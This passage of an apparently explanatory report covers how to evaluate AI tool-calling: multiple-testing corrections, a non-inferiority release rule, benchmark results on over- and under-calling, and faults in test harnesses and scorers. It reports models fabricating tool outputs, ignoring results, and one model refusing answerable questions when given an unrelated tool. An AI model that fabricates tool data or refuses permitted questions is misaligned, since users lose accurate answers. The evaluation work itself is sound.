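The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 categories, a category counts as changed only if chance would produce such a large difference less than 0.25% of the time. This keeps the risk of any false alarm to 5% but makes real changes harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 370 examples per version instead of about 200. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real changes. It applies the 0.25% limit only to the category with the strongest evidence, then 5%/19 to the next, 5%/18 to the one after that,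 and stops at the first category that misses its limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the categories it flags. It suits a team that is choosing which categories to investigate and can tolerate a few false alarms.

Partial pooling takes a different approach. It pulls each category's result toward the average of similar categories, and pulls harder when the category has few examples. A simple version is

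adjusted accuracy = (number correct + *m* × group average) / (*n* + *m*)

where *m* is larger if the categories usually have similar results. With a group average of 90% and *m* = 20, a category with 12 correct out of 20 moves from 60% to 75%. One with 120 correct out of 200 moves only to 63%, because luck is a much less plausible explanation for such a result.

Researchers usually do this with a mixed model, which estimates the typical level and the differences around it together. NIST used mixed models to estimate the difficulty of individual questions from the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions, some of which can be checked against the data. Bowyer and colleagues instead want each subtask analysed separately, because results from different tasks don't come from the same distribution.

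For tool use, a sensible compromise is to pool results only from categories that test the same kind of behaviour. The team can pool results for missing order numbers and missing delivery dates, since both test whether the model asks for the missing information. If the team pooled a small category of forbidden refunds with 15 categories of ordinary calls, the good results on ordinary calls would raise the refund score and hide the failure that the refund category was meant to expose.

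### A release rule

A common release rule blocks an update only if some category has become significantly worse. This rewards weak testing, because smaller samples make a real decline harder to detect. With 45 examples per version, a fall from 90% to 80% would get through about three times in four, and with ten, almost nothing would block a release.

A better rule requires the developer to show that performance has not dropped too much in any important category. Before the test, the developer sets a margin for each category, which is the largest drop it will accept. It then runs both versions on the same examples and calculates a 95% interval for the change in each category.

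- If the whole interval lies above the margin, the category passes. With a margin of 5 points, an interval from −3 to +4 passes.
- If the whole interval lies below the margin, as with −12 to −6, the update has failed and needs repair.
- If the interval includes the margin, as with −8 to +1, the test can't settle the question. The release waits for more examples.

Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it to check that a new treatment isn't much worse than the standard one. Under this rule, a model tested on fewer examples is harder to release.

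Official guidance from 2026 supports parts of this approach. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring the components of a skill separately and using power analysis to judge whether a test has enough items. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents that use tools. A draft that NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* has a section on analysing and reporting results, but its practices are voluntary. In their comment on that draft, the Princeton researchers suggest that thresholds could inform decisions about AI systems much as they do in aviation, where an aircraft system must meet reliability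 targets that depend on the consequences of a failure.

The shop can derive its margins from the cost of mistakes. Suppose its assistant handles 10,000 requests a month, and 500 of them are for late refunds, which the rules forbid. Each refund the model wrongly grants costs $60, so a drop of one percentage point in accuracy on these requests means five more wrong refunds, or $300 a month. If the owner will accept up to $1,500 a month in extra costs from any one category, the margin for late refunds is 5 points. The same calculation, rounded down, gives the other margins.

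| Category | Requests a month | Cost of a mistake | Tolerated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call is right | 7,000 | $5 | 4 points |
| A value is missing | 1,500 | $20 | 5 points |
| No tool fits | 1,000 | $15 | 10 points |
| The rules forbid a refund | 500 | $60 | 5 points |

The team runs the old and new versions on 300 independent examples from each category.

| Category | Old | New | Change, with 95% interval | Tolerated loss | Result |
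|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A call is right | 88% | 93% | +5 (+1.7 to +8.3) | 4 | Pass |
| A value is missing | 80% | 82% | +2 (−1.6 to +5.6) | 5 | Pass |
| No tool fits | 90% | 90% | 0 (−2.8 to +2.8) | 10 | Pass |
| The rules forbid a refund | 94% | 84% | −10 (−14.1 to −5.9) | 5 | **Block** |
| **Overall, weighted by requests** | **87.3%** | **90.6%** | **+3.3 (+0.9 to +5.7)** | | |

In the refund category, the new version got 36 examples wrong that the old one got right, and fixed six. The intervals come from the paired formula, which uses the normal approximation that Bowyer and colleagues warn about. A common small-sample adjustment, which adds half an example to each of the four possible outcomes, changes no category limit by more than 0.1 points.

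The interval for the overall improvement excludes zero, but the rule still blocks the release. The costs support that decision, because fewer mistakes on calls and missing values would save the shop $2,350 a month, while 50 more wrongful refunds would cost it $3,000.

At $40 per refund, the two approaches would lead to different decisions. The update would save the shop $350 a month overall, but the refund category wouldn't pass. Its margin would widen to 7.5 points, but the interval would still include larger losses. If the owner cares only about total cost, a cost-weighted score is enough and the category rule is too strict. The rule makes more sense when savings in one category can't make up for harm in another, for example because a mistake is irreversible or because the harm falls on different people.

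If the margin applies only to the change from the previous version, losses can add up across updates. Ten updates could each lose 3 points in a category and still pass, for a total loss of 30 points. The team can prevent this by also setting a minimum accuracy for each category, or by always comparing with the same reference version.

### Would such a rule block everything?

When a release rule covers many categories, at least one interval is likely to include an unacceptable loss by chance, even if the update did no harm. Suppose an update leaves performance unchanged in every category, the margin is 5 points, and the two versions disagree on 6% of examples. A category with 300 examples then has a 94% chance of passing. If the rule covers 20 such categories and their results are independent, the chance that all of them pass is only about 30%.

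A Bonferroni correction would make this worse by widening the intervals, and it isn't needed here. The correction limits false alarms when any one of many tests can trigger a conclusion, but this rule requires every category to pass. If the update has really lost more than the margin in the refund category, the update will pass that category's test at most about 2.5% of the time, however many other categories there are.

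The team can make the rule workable by applying it only to categories where a mistake is serious or hard to undo. With four such categories, the chance that an unchanged update passes rises to 79%. The report can still include the other categories, with a correction for false alarms, and a gap in one of them can prompt an investigation without blocking the release. The team can also merge categories that test the same behaviour and where mistakes are equally serious, then set one margin for the group.

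Using more examples also helps. With about 440 per category instead of 300, each unchanged category has a 99% chance of passing, and all 20 pass 82% of the time. Narrower margins require many more examples. Under the same assumptions, a 5-point margin takes about 190 examples for an 80% chance of passing, and a 2-point margin takes nearly 1,200. A team that can't collect that many should report that its test can't rule out a 2-point loss, and rely on another safeguard, such as having a person approve each refund.

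When a result is inconclusive, the team may add examples, but it should plan this in advance. If it keeps adding a few at a time and stops as soon as the category passes, a bad update has many chances to pass by luck. One simple plan allows a single extension and uses a 97.5% interval for both tests, which keeps the total risk close to that of a single test.

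## How often do models call tools when they should not?

Published rates of over-calling range from zero to 98%. They vary with the model, with how closely the offered tool resembles what the user wants, and probably with whether the prompt explains when not to call the tool.

### How *ToolFailBench* works

*ToolFailBench*, which Soni published in July 2026, has 1,000 tasks, with 200 each in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each task is a single request with no follow-up. In every domain, 150 tasks require a tool and 50 are control tasks, which the model should answer without using one. Both kinds come with the same nine tools.

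The tools are simulated. For tasks that require a tool, Soni made the tool return a value that differs from what the model probably learned in training. A stock price tool might return $247.83 when the model would probably answer about $180 from its training data. If the model answers $180, it either didn't call the tool or didn't use the result.

Every response gets one label, by majority vote of a rule-based program and two language models.

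| Kind of task | Label | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Tool required | Correct | Called the tool and reported $247.83 |
| Tool required | Tool-Skip | Made no valid call |
| Tool required | Result-Ignore | Called the tool but gave another price |
| Tool required | Output-Fabrication | Called the tool but added data it had not returned |
| Control | Correct | Gave the right answer without a call |
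| Control | Unnecessary-Tool-Use | Called a tool |
| Control | Wrong-Answer | Made no call but gave a wrong answer |

Soni ranks 19 models by clean tool use, the share of correct responses on the tasks that require a tool. These are eight of them:

| Model | Clean tool use | Tool-Skip | Unnecessary-Tool-Use | Control tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 (1st) | 86.33% | 11.80% | 0.81% | 97.18% |
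| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (5th) | 79.28% | 15.64% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini (6th) | 79.14% | 14.17% | 0% | 97.20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (8th) | 79.00% | 18.57% | 0% | 98.00% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (12th) | 76.47% | 18.85% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (17th) | 65.28% | 28.53% | 0% | 95.16% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (18th) | 62.58% | 24.23% | 77.73% | 8.91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (19th) | 47.32% | 20.64% | 98.39% | 0% |

Apart from the two Llama models, no model over-called (called a tool when it should not have) on more than 1.61% of the control tasks, and 12 of the 17 never over-called. With 250 control tasks, a model that never over-called in the test could still have a true over-calling rate of about 1.2%.

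The same 17 models have Tool-Skip rates of 12% to 29%. A model that never called a tool would also have a perfect over-calling rate, so it helps to read the two rates together. The Tool-Skip rates probably overstate under-calling, because the two language models that label the responses are told to count a call to the wrong tool as a skip. This may explain why Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on nearly every control task but was marked as skipping the tool on a fifth of the tasks that required one.

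Ignored results were a smaller problem for most models, but the rate varied by domain. The median rate for the 17 models, as counted by the rule-based program, was 12% in finance and under 1% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models may have memorized share prices more strongly than most of the other data.

### Close on calls, far apart on control tasks

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B rank next to each other. On the tasks that require a tool, Llama scores 62.58% (95% interval 59% to 66%) and Qwen scores 65.28% (62% to 69%). If they were equally good at these tasks, a gap this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. On the control tasks, Llama scores 8.91% and Qwen scores 95.16%.

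A buyer who saw only the clean tool use score would have little reason to prefer one model to the other. Adding control tasks to an overall score might not help much. If they had 5% of the weight, the totals would be 59.9% and 66.8%, a gap of about seven points, even though the models differ by 86 points on the control tasks.

Size doesn't explain the difference. Qwen2.5-7B has about a tenth as many parameters as Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen2.5-72B, about the same size as the Llama model, gets 98.00% of the control tasks right, 89 points more than Llama-3.1-70B. Within the Llama family, moving from the 8B to the 70B model raised clean tool use by 15 points and cut ignored results from 30% to 11%, but the larger model still called a tool on 78% of the control tasks and answered another 13% directly but incorrectly.

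These control tasks are easy cases where the model should not call a tool. They ask about general ideas, such as how dollar-cost averaging (investing a fixed sum at regular intervals) works. The system prompt for the finance tasks also tells the model to answer questions like "Explain X" from its own knowledge, and warns that a call would waste the user's time. The near-zero rates therefore show that 17 models can follow a clear instruction, but give little evidence of what those models would do without one. The Llama models made unnecessary calls even with the instruction.

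Soni treats over-calling as a trait of the Llama 3.1 family. Two other groups used different questions and software and also found heavy over-calling in Llama models, so a fault in one test is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### *When2Call*'s results

In *When2Call*, Ross and colleagues had already found a similar contrast between the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, which date from 2024. They gave each of these models a prewritten response for each of the four actions and recorded which one it rated most probable, rather than having it write its own. They also reported each model's scores on BFCL's live calls and irrelevance cases.

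| Model | Correct calls (BFCL) | Irrelevance (BFCL) | *When2Call* accuracy | Chose a call when no tools were offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.2% | 52.9% | 45.1% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.6% | 46.6% | 46.5% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 40.0% | 44.2% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 36.5% | 46.1% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 22.9% | 37.7% | 53.5% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.1% | 51.4% | 50.9% | 21% |
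| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69.3% | 61.1% | 49.2% | 23% |

The largest models of the two families are a point apart on correct calls and 25 points apart on irrelevance.

Larger models made better calls, but they weren't clearly better at deciding whether to make one. In the Llama family, irrelevance scores fell as model size increased, though the smallest model may have scored 52.9% only because it rarely made a proper call at all. All seven Qwen models scored between 48.9% and 53.5% on *When2Call*, and the smallest scored highest. Ross and colleagues think the training data for each size may explain these results, but they didn't test this.

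The last column is the tool hallucination rate, measured on the 258 questions that come with no tools. Among the models that Ross and colleagues hadn't trained, xLAM 8x22B had the lowest rate, at 9%. A model may choose a prewritten call that it would never have written itself, so these rates might not match what the models do in normal use.

Models with an overall accuracy near 50% can make very different mistakes. Ross and colleagues' appendix includes confusion matrices, which are grids showing the mistakes several of the models made. The table below converts part of two of these grids into percentages.

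| Right action | Llama 3.1 70B: chose a call | Llama 3.1 70B: chose correctly | Qwen 2.5 72B: chose a call | Qwen 2.5 72B: chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 99.6% | 99.6% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| Ask | 95.0% | 4.1% | 34.4% | 64.4% |
| Decline | 79.5% | 3.9% | 36.9% | 4.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B behaved much like the always-call policy described earlier. It scored 38% in the grid, and the policy would score 35% on this test. (Llama's score in the main table is 46%, possibly because Ross and colleagues adjusted that figure for response length.) Qwen 2.5 72B was far better at asking for missing information, but it also missed 14% of the calls it should have made.

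On the decline cases, Qwen avoided a call 63% of the time, close to its 61% on BFCL's irrelevance cases. But it declined in only 4% of cases. It asked the user a question that couldn't help in 46% and made up an answer in 13%. BFCL's rule checks only whether the model made a call, so all of these responses would pass.

Ross and colleagues tested three closed OpenAI models by having each write free responses to 300 questions. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the three, then sorted all the responses, including its own, into the four actions.

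| Model | Irrelevance (BFCL) | *When2Call* accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 80.7% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 35.6% | 64.3% |

GPT-4-Turbo had the best score on *When2Call* and by far the worst on irrelevance. With 300 questions, its three-point lead over GPT-4o could easily be chance, but its 48-point deficit on irrelevance is too large to be chance. A team that chose between these two models by irrelevance score alone would learn little about how they handle near misses and missing values.

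The closed models' tool hallucination rates were 22% to 41%, no better than those of many open models. But only 18 of the 300 questions came without tools, so a rate of 22% has a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 45%.

### Irrelevance scores for newer models

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built EvalTree, ran BFCL's irrelevance test on newer models. The leading models they studied include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Top-tier models averaged 80.2% and open models 62.5%. On average, then, the top-tier models called an irrelevant tool about one time in five, far more often than nearly all the models in Soni's test.

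The prompt is one likely reason for the difference. The requests also differ: many in BFCL ask for a specific result, such as the area of a triangle, while Soni's control tasks ask for explanations. So even when the tool is plainly wrong for the request, a model's over-calling rate on one test may not carry over to another.

Some small models do about as well as the top-tier average. *TOUMAII* (2026) reports that Granite 4.1 3B scored 76.0% on irrelevance in BFCL V4. Before further training, the small model in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) scored 81.1% on live irrelevance cases and 88.8% on the other irrelevance cases.

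A high irrelevance score can also mean that a model hardly ever calls tools. The Hermes model that scored 100% on irrelevance and 0% on every kind of call was one example from 2024. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) also found nearly perfect scores in BFCL's hallucination group for Minerva-7B and Moonlight-16B, which struggle with even simple calls, and treats those scores as outliers. Of the remaining models, GPT-5 nano scored highest, followed closely by gpt-oss-20b and two Qwen3 models.

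BFCL's relevance category, where the model should call a tool, should reveal models that refrain even when a call is needed, but it has only 16 examples in V4. Granite 4.1 3B scored 81.25% there, or 13 out of 16, with a confidence interval of 57% to 93%. Accuracy on the ordinary call categories, which have hundreds of examples, is a better check on whether a model that refrains from calling tools can also use them.

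### Filtering out doubtful calls

Could software catch unwarranted calls before they run? Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, tried this with three small open models. They used a score that penalises wrong calls:

score = (*C* − *I*) / *N*

*C* is the number of correct responses, *I* is the number of incorrect ones, and *N* is the total. An "I don't know" response counts toward neither *C* nor *I*. Under this rule, a call is worth making only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

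The filter runs the model several times on the same request and measures how much the results differ. A small classifier then estimates whether the call is reliable. It can use the text of the calls, the probabilities the model gave to its words, and the model's internal state. If the call seems unreliable, the filter replaces it with "I don't know".

| BFCL category (Llama-3.2-3B) | No filter | Text only | Text and probabilities | All three |
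|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python calls | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.738 | 0.743 |
| Irrelevance | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.217 | 0.229 |

If the unfiltered model never abstained, a score of 0.710 means it was right about 86% of the time, and a score of 0.025 means about 51%. Broecker and colleagues counted a case as right only if the model was right on every repetition.

Comparing the text of repeated calls barely helped with irrelevance, which suggests that the model often made nearly the same unwarranted call each time. Broecker and colleagues report this kind of failure elsewhere, in a case where a model asked to average a list of decimal numbers requested a function for whole numbers in all five attempts. Because the attempts agreed, the filter classified the request as reliable.

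The scoring rule also limits how much the filter can gain on irrelevance cases, because it gives the filter zero for refusing even though refusing is the right action. A perfect filter, which stopped every wrong response and no right ones, would score only about 0.51. Against that limit, the improvement to 0.229 is larger than it looks, but the filter still lets many unwarranted calls through.

### Calling a tool when the model knows the answer

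In irrelevance cases, the available tool can't help, while in other no-call cases it could help but the model doesn't need it. Researchers call the use of a tool the model doesn't need "tool overuse," and Soni credits *SMART*, by Qian and colleagues (2025), with studying it.

By default, models seem to use tools very freely. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports between 2,100 and 4,400 calls per model on 2,250 single-step questions, or roughly one to two calls per question. Many of the questions were simple enough to answer without a tool.

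Zeng and colleagues studied overuse with GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and a tool that runs Python programs. Each model first tried every problem eight times without the tool. The researchers classed a problem as simple for a model if the model solved it in at least half of the attempts, and as complex otherwise. They then offered the tool and let the model decide whether to use it.

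| Model | Simple: accuracy without the tool | Simple: accuracy with the tool available | Simple: calls per problem | Complex: calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 86.5% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3% | 94.2% | 0.98 | 1.26 |
| GLM-4.6 | 95.2% | 90.2% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2% | 97.6% | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 39.4% | 0.70 | 0.58 |

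Gemini 3 Pro used the tool almost as often on problems it could already solve as on those it usually failed. A model with good judgement would show a large difference between the last two columns. GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.6 made few calls on either kind of problem, so they avoided overuse but may not have used the tool where it would have helped.

The accuracy columns need more caution because Zeng and colleagues appear, from their description, to have used the same eight attempts to sort the problems and to measure accuracy without the tool. If so, luck would affect the comparison. Some problems would count as simple because the model happened to do well on them, and its accuracy on those problems would tend to fall on a second try, with or without a tool. Its accuracy on problems classed as complex would tend to rise.

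GLM-4.6 made only ten calls per hundred attempts at complex problems, so the calls could have corrected at most ten answers in a hundred. Its accuracy rose by 28 points, so something other than tool use also affects the results. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the table omits, failed 959 of these school problems by this measure, compared with 85 for the much older Qwen2.5-7B, so the test may not have parsed its answers properly.

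A second experiment largely avoids the sorting problem. Zeng and colleagues had models answer each question, including harder competition problems, 1,024 times without tools to measure precisely how often they could solve it unaided. On questions it nearly always got right without tools, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls, and having the tool tended to lower its accuracy. On questions it got right less than 20% of the time, it often made no call at all, and so did Gemini 3. These models called too often on easy questions and too rarely on hard ones, so lowering the total number of calls could have fixed only the first problem.

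Asking a model to think before it acts can also cause under-calling. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports that prompting Llama-3.1-8B to reason first cut its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%. The model described the calls it would make but never produced a valid one, so it would have had an excellent over-calling rate despite the drop in accuracy.

### When a related tool is available

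Most of those tests do not show what a model does instead of making an unnecessary call. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects for *When Tools Get in the Way*. In each pair, one question requires the subject's tool ("What is the current weather in Paris?") and the other needs only general knowledge of the same subject ("Which atmospheric layer contains most weather?").

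Six models answered the general knowledge questions twice, first without tools and then with the related tool available. Paturi and colleagues, unlike Soni, did not tell the models to use or avoid the tool. The last column below comes from the questions that did require the tool.

| Model | Correct with no tool | Correct with an unneeded tool | Called the unneeded tool | Missed a needed call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
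| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 14.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100% | 16.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranks second when models are judged only on avoiding unnecessary calls, but it gave by far the fewest correct answers. In at least 69% of cases, it neither called the tool nor answered correctly. For example, it could identify an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but when given a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. A test that checked only for tool calls would have marked that reply as correct.

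Grok 4.1 Fast called the unneeded tool in 16% of cases but still answered every question correctly, so over-calling wasted time and money but didn't reduce its accuracy. In Soni's test, the reasoning version of the same model over-called on only 0.4% of control tasks. The two tests used different questions as well as different prompts, so we can't tell from the gap how much the instructions helped. But a model that almost never over-calls on easy cases may still do so on harder ones.

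Part of the difficulty seems to come from tools that nearly fit the question. With a tool for definite integrals available, the median model answered only 37% of questions about indefinite integrals correctly. Paturi and colleagues conclude that models do worst when the tool's function is closest to the question. But their results include an exception. With a unit converter available, the median was 91% on questions about units of measurement. The converter could even answer a question such as "How many metres are in one kilometre?", so calling it would be unnecessary rather than useless.

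These results come from one run per question, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier. A Gemini model judged the answers, but each question had a single correct answer, which leaves less room for bias.

Paturi and colleagues then added a short instruction that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer. On questions that didn't require the tool, the share of correct answers rose from 38% to 84% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 23% to 64% for Flash-Lite. Both models also did better on the questions that required the tool.

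The harm was mainly to the two models that had little to gain from the instruction. GPT-OSS 20B improved by 0.6 points on the general knowledge questions, but the rate at which it used the tool when needed dropped from 94% to 72%. Grok's rate dropped from nearly 100% to 90%, and it also did slightly worse on general knowledge. A developer who gave every model the same instruction and checked only for unnecessary calls would have missed the harm to both.

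## How can one tell a failing model from a faulty test?

In the test by Paturi and colleagues, telling some models that tools were optional changed their scores. A category score therefore depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software that writes the prompt, finds tool calls in the output, runs the tools and scores the result. A fault in it can make a good model fail a category or let a bad one pass. It's best to check the harness's parts in the order they run, because an early fault corrupts everything after it.

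| What to check | What to look at | Sign of a faulty test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | The full text that the model received | The text is cut off, or tells the model to make a call |
| Output parser | The raw output beside the log of executed calls | The output contains a call but the log is empty |
| Reference answer | The stored answer beside the tool results | The answer doesn't follow from the results |
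| Scorer | The expected and actual final records | They differ only in irrelevant details, or doing nothing passes |
| Judge | Several verdicts on one saved response | The verdict changes |
| Random variation | Scores from repeated runs | The gap is no larger than the usual difference between runs |

### The prompt template

A chat template combines the messages and tool descriptions into one text, with markers that show who is speaking. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case where this went wrong. A developer ran Kimi K2 on 4,000 test requests using vLLM, which is open-source software for running language models. The model made 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on the servers of its maker, Moonshot AI.

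The main cause was a setting that vLLM did not pass on. As a result, the prompt ended after the user's message, without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. The developer discovered this by building the prompt separately and sending it directly to the model, which resolved most of the failures. After repairs to the template and related software, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000.

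In a test with categories, the cut-off prompt would have made the model appear to call tools far too rarely but do very well on cases that needed no call. The model also had a real weakness, because over 300 calls still failed validation after the repairs, and in some of them it had called a tool that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's own service prevents this by restricting what the model can write.

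A template can change the score even when it leaves nothing out. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (ICML, 2026), Liu, Qian and colleagues gave three Qwen models the same conversation history in two formats. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the models scored 6 to 8 points higher when each message had its own turn than when the harness put the whole history into one user message. Reasoning models scored 2 to 5 points higher when the history included their earlier reasoning. A few extra instructions in the system prompt helped Qwen3-4B at least as much as reinforcement learning typically does. Repeating a test with the same settings would not reveal any of these effects.

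### Did the template cause Llama's over-calling?

The Llama 3.1 models called tools on most of Soni's control tasks. The standard prompt in Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation may be part of the cause. It lists the available functions and tells the model to "please respond with a JSON for a function call", but doesn't mention answering directly. Another format in the same documentation is less forceful and only explains what to write if the model chooses to call a function.

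The same instruction appears in template code posted in *Improve chat template for function calling*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In another discussion there, *Chat template is not consistent with documentation?*, ejschwartz objects that the template tells the model to make a call "even when it doesn't make sense".

Soni ran the open models on vLLM but doesn't say which template the Llama models received. vLLM's *Tool Calling* guide recommends an adjusted version of the official template for Llama 3.1, while Qwen2.5 comes with its own. So although the two families had the same questions, tools and system prompt, the full text they received probably differed. If the Llama template included an instruction to respond with a function call, it conflicted with Soni's instruction to answer conceptual questions directly.

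Some evidence from newer Llama models supports this explanation. Llama 3.3 70B, which improved so much when Paturi and colleagues told it that tools were optional, has the same prompt format as Llama 3.1, according to Meta's *Llama 3.3* documentation. In *feat*, a note on a change to the Llama Stack software, ehhuang (2025) reports that the default prompt for Llama 3.2 and 3.3 led to too many tool calls. Rewriting the prompt cut Llama 3.3 70B's calls from 70 to 39 on 20 questions. But the model still made at least one call for every question, so the change reduced repeated calls but did not show that the model could answer without calling a tool.

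Other evidence suggests that the template isn't the whole explanation. Meta warns that the 8B model itself can't reliably hold a conversation while its prompt contains tool definitions, and advises removing them for ordinary chat. Llama 3.1 70B also often chose a tool call on *When2Call* questions that came with no tools, where a template would have had no functions to introduce.

The template may well have contributed, but none of these tests isolates its effect. A direct test would run Soni's 1,000 tasks on the same model with and without the instruction to respond with a function call. If over-calling fell sharply without the instruction and the model still made the necessary calls, the instruction would be the main cause. Until somebody does this, Soni's over-calling rates for the Llama models describe each model together with its prompt, which is still useful to a company that plans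 to use both.

### The output parser

When the model can choose whether to call a tool, vLLM lets it write anything and then searches the text for a call. A parser written for one format can miss a call in another. In one case, Kimi K2 labelled a call "search:2", but the parser required labels to start with "functions." and discarded the call.

When a test fails to detect a call the model made, the error lowers the model's score if a call was right and raises it if a call was wrong. Unreadable output therefore passed BFCL's irrelevance cases, where the model should make no call. Testers can find these errors by searching the raw output for text that resembles a call and checking whether the log records one.

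Soni ran 22 models but ranked only 19, partly because of such problems. GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B completed no clean calls on the tasks that required a tool. Some of their answers still named the tool as the source and gave a plausible value, but the system prompt asked for that format, so the wording isn't evidence of a call. The GLM log contains no calls, while the parser may have missed some of Mistral's. Leaving Mistral out of the ranking is therefore reasonable, but leaving out GLM may remove the study's worst case of under-calling.

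Soni excluded a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, because its output contained raw tokens (the units in which a model generates text) that the software hadn't converted properly, so a score would have been meaningless. A team should write its exclusion rules before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to call a bad result a broken run.

### The reference answer and the scorer

A harness that reads the output correctly may still compare it with a wrong answer or apply a bad rule. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, an audit published by Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues in July 2026, measured how often this happens. Three experts spent a total of 89 hours reviewing the prompts, calls, tool results and replies for 496 tasks, and disagreed with the official verdict on 92.

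| Benchmark | How it scores | Tasks reviewed | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL V4 | Compares calls and simulated records with stored ones | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | Checks the database and the reply | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas (large tool collections) | A language model checks the reply's claims | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench (large tool collections) | A language model judges the attempt | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
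| **Total** | | **496** | **92 (18.5%)** |

Each benchmark's rate comes from one model, so another model could produce a different rate. The audit also doesn't report call and no-call cases separately.

One τ²-Bench task had a wrong reference answer. The user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, and made all five expected tool calls. The benchmark failed it because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. (The audit that reports this example lists it under retail although it concerns flights, so the audit's records may need checking too.) A tester can catch such errors by working out the answer from the tool results, starting with tasks where several strong models give the same answer and the benchmark marks it wrong.

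In other cases, the stored answer is right but the scorer compares too much. Of 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks that Vaghasiya and colleagues inspected, the benchmark marked 25 as failed, and in 20 of those the simulated records didn't match the expected ones. Some agents had missed a required action, while others had done what the user wanted but left records that differed in punctuation or in a field that didn't matter.

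A scorer can also compare too little. In another τ²-Bench task, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool. The database was unchanged, and the benchmark accepted this as correct. This matters for no-call categories, where the database should stay unchanged whenever the model should decline, so the scorer can't distinguish a proper refusal from an agent that gave up. One quick check is to score a program that never calls a tool. If the program passes any case that requires a call, the scorer is faulty.

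A team can estimate how far these errors distort a category. Suppose the scorer fails a share *f* of the correct responses and passes a share *g* of the incorrect ones. If the observed score is *s*, the true accuracy is

*a* = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *f* − *g*)

If a test fails 15% of correct responses (*f*) and passes 5% of incorrect ones (*g*), an observed score of 81% corresponds to a true accuracy of 95%. To estimate *f* and *g*, a team has to review a sample of passes as well as failures, because reviewing only failures will reveal only the grading errors that lowered the score.

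Scorer errors can also favour one model over another. Vaghasiya and colleagues built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, on which Sonnet-4.6 passed 66 of 70 tasks and GPT-4o-mini passed 58. Human reviewers gave them 66 and 64, so the scorer had widened a gap of two tasks to eight. Tool-Veritas still agreed with the reviewers on 95.5% of verdicts. That rate isn't directly comparable with those of the four benchmarks in the audit, because Tool-Veritas uses different tasks.

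### The judge

Soni also measured how often the three raters, a rule-based program and two language models, agreed on a label. For unnecessary tool use, raw agreement was 95%, but kappa was only 0.23. Kappa measures how much the raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the raters applied each label as often as they do now, but at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When a label is rare, raters agree most of the time just by not using it, so *p*ₑ is high. This invented example has two raters and 1,000 responses:

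| How common the label is | Both apply it | Only one applies it | Neither applies it | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 475 | 50 | 475 | 95% | 0.90 |
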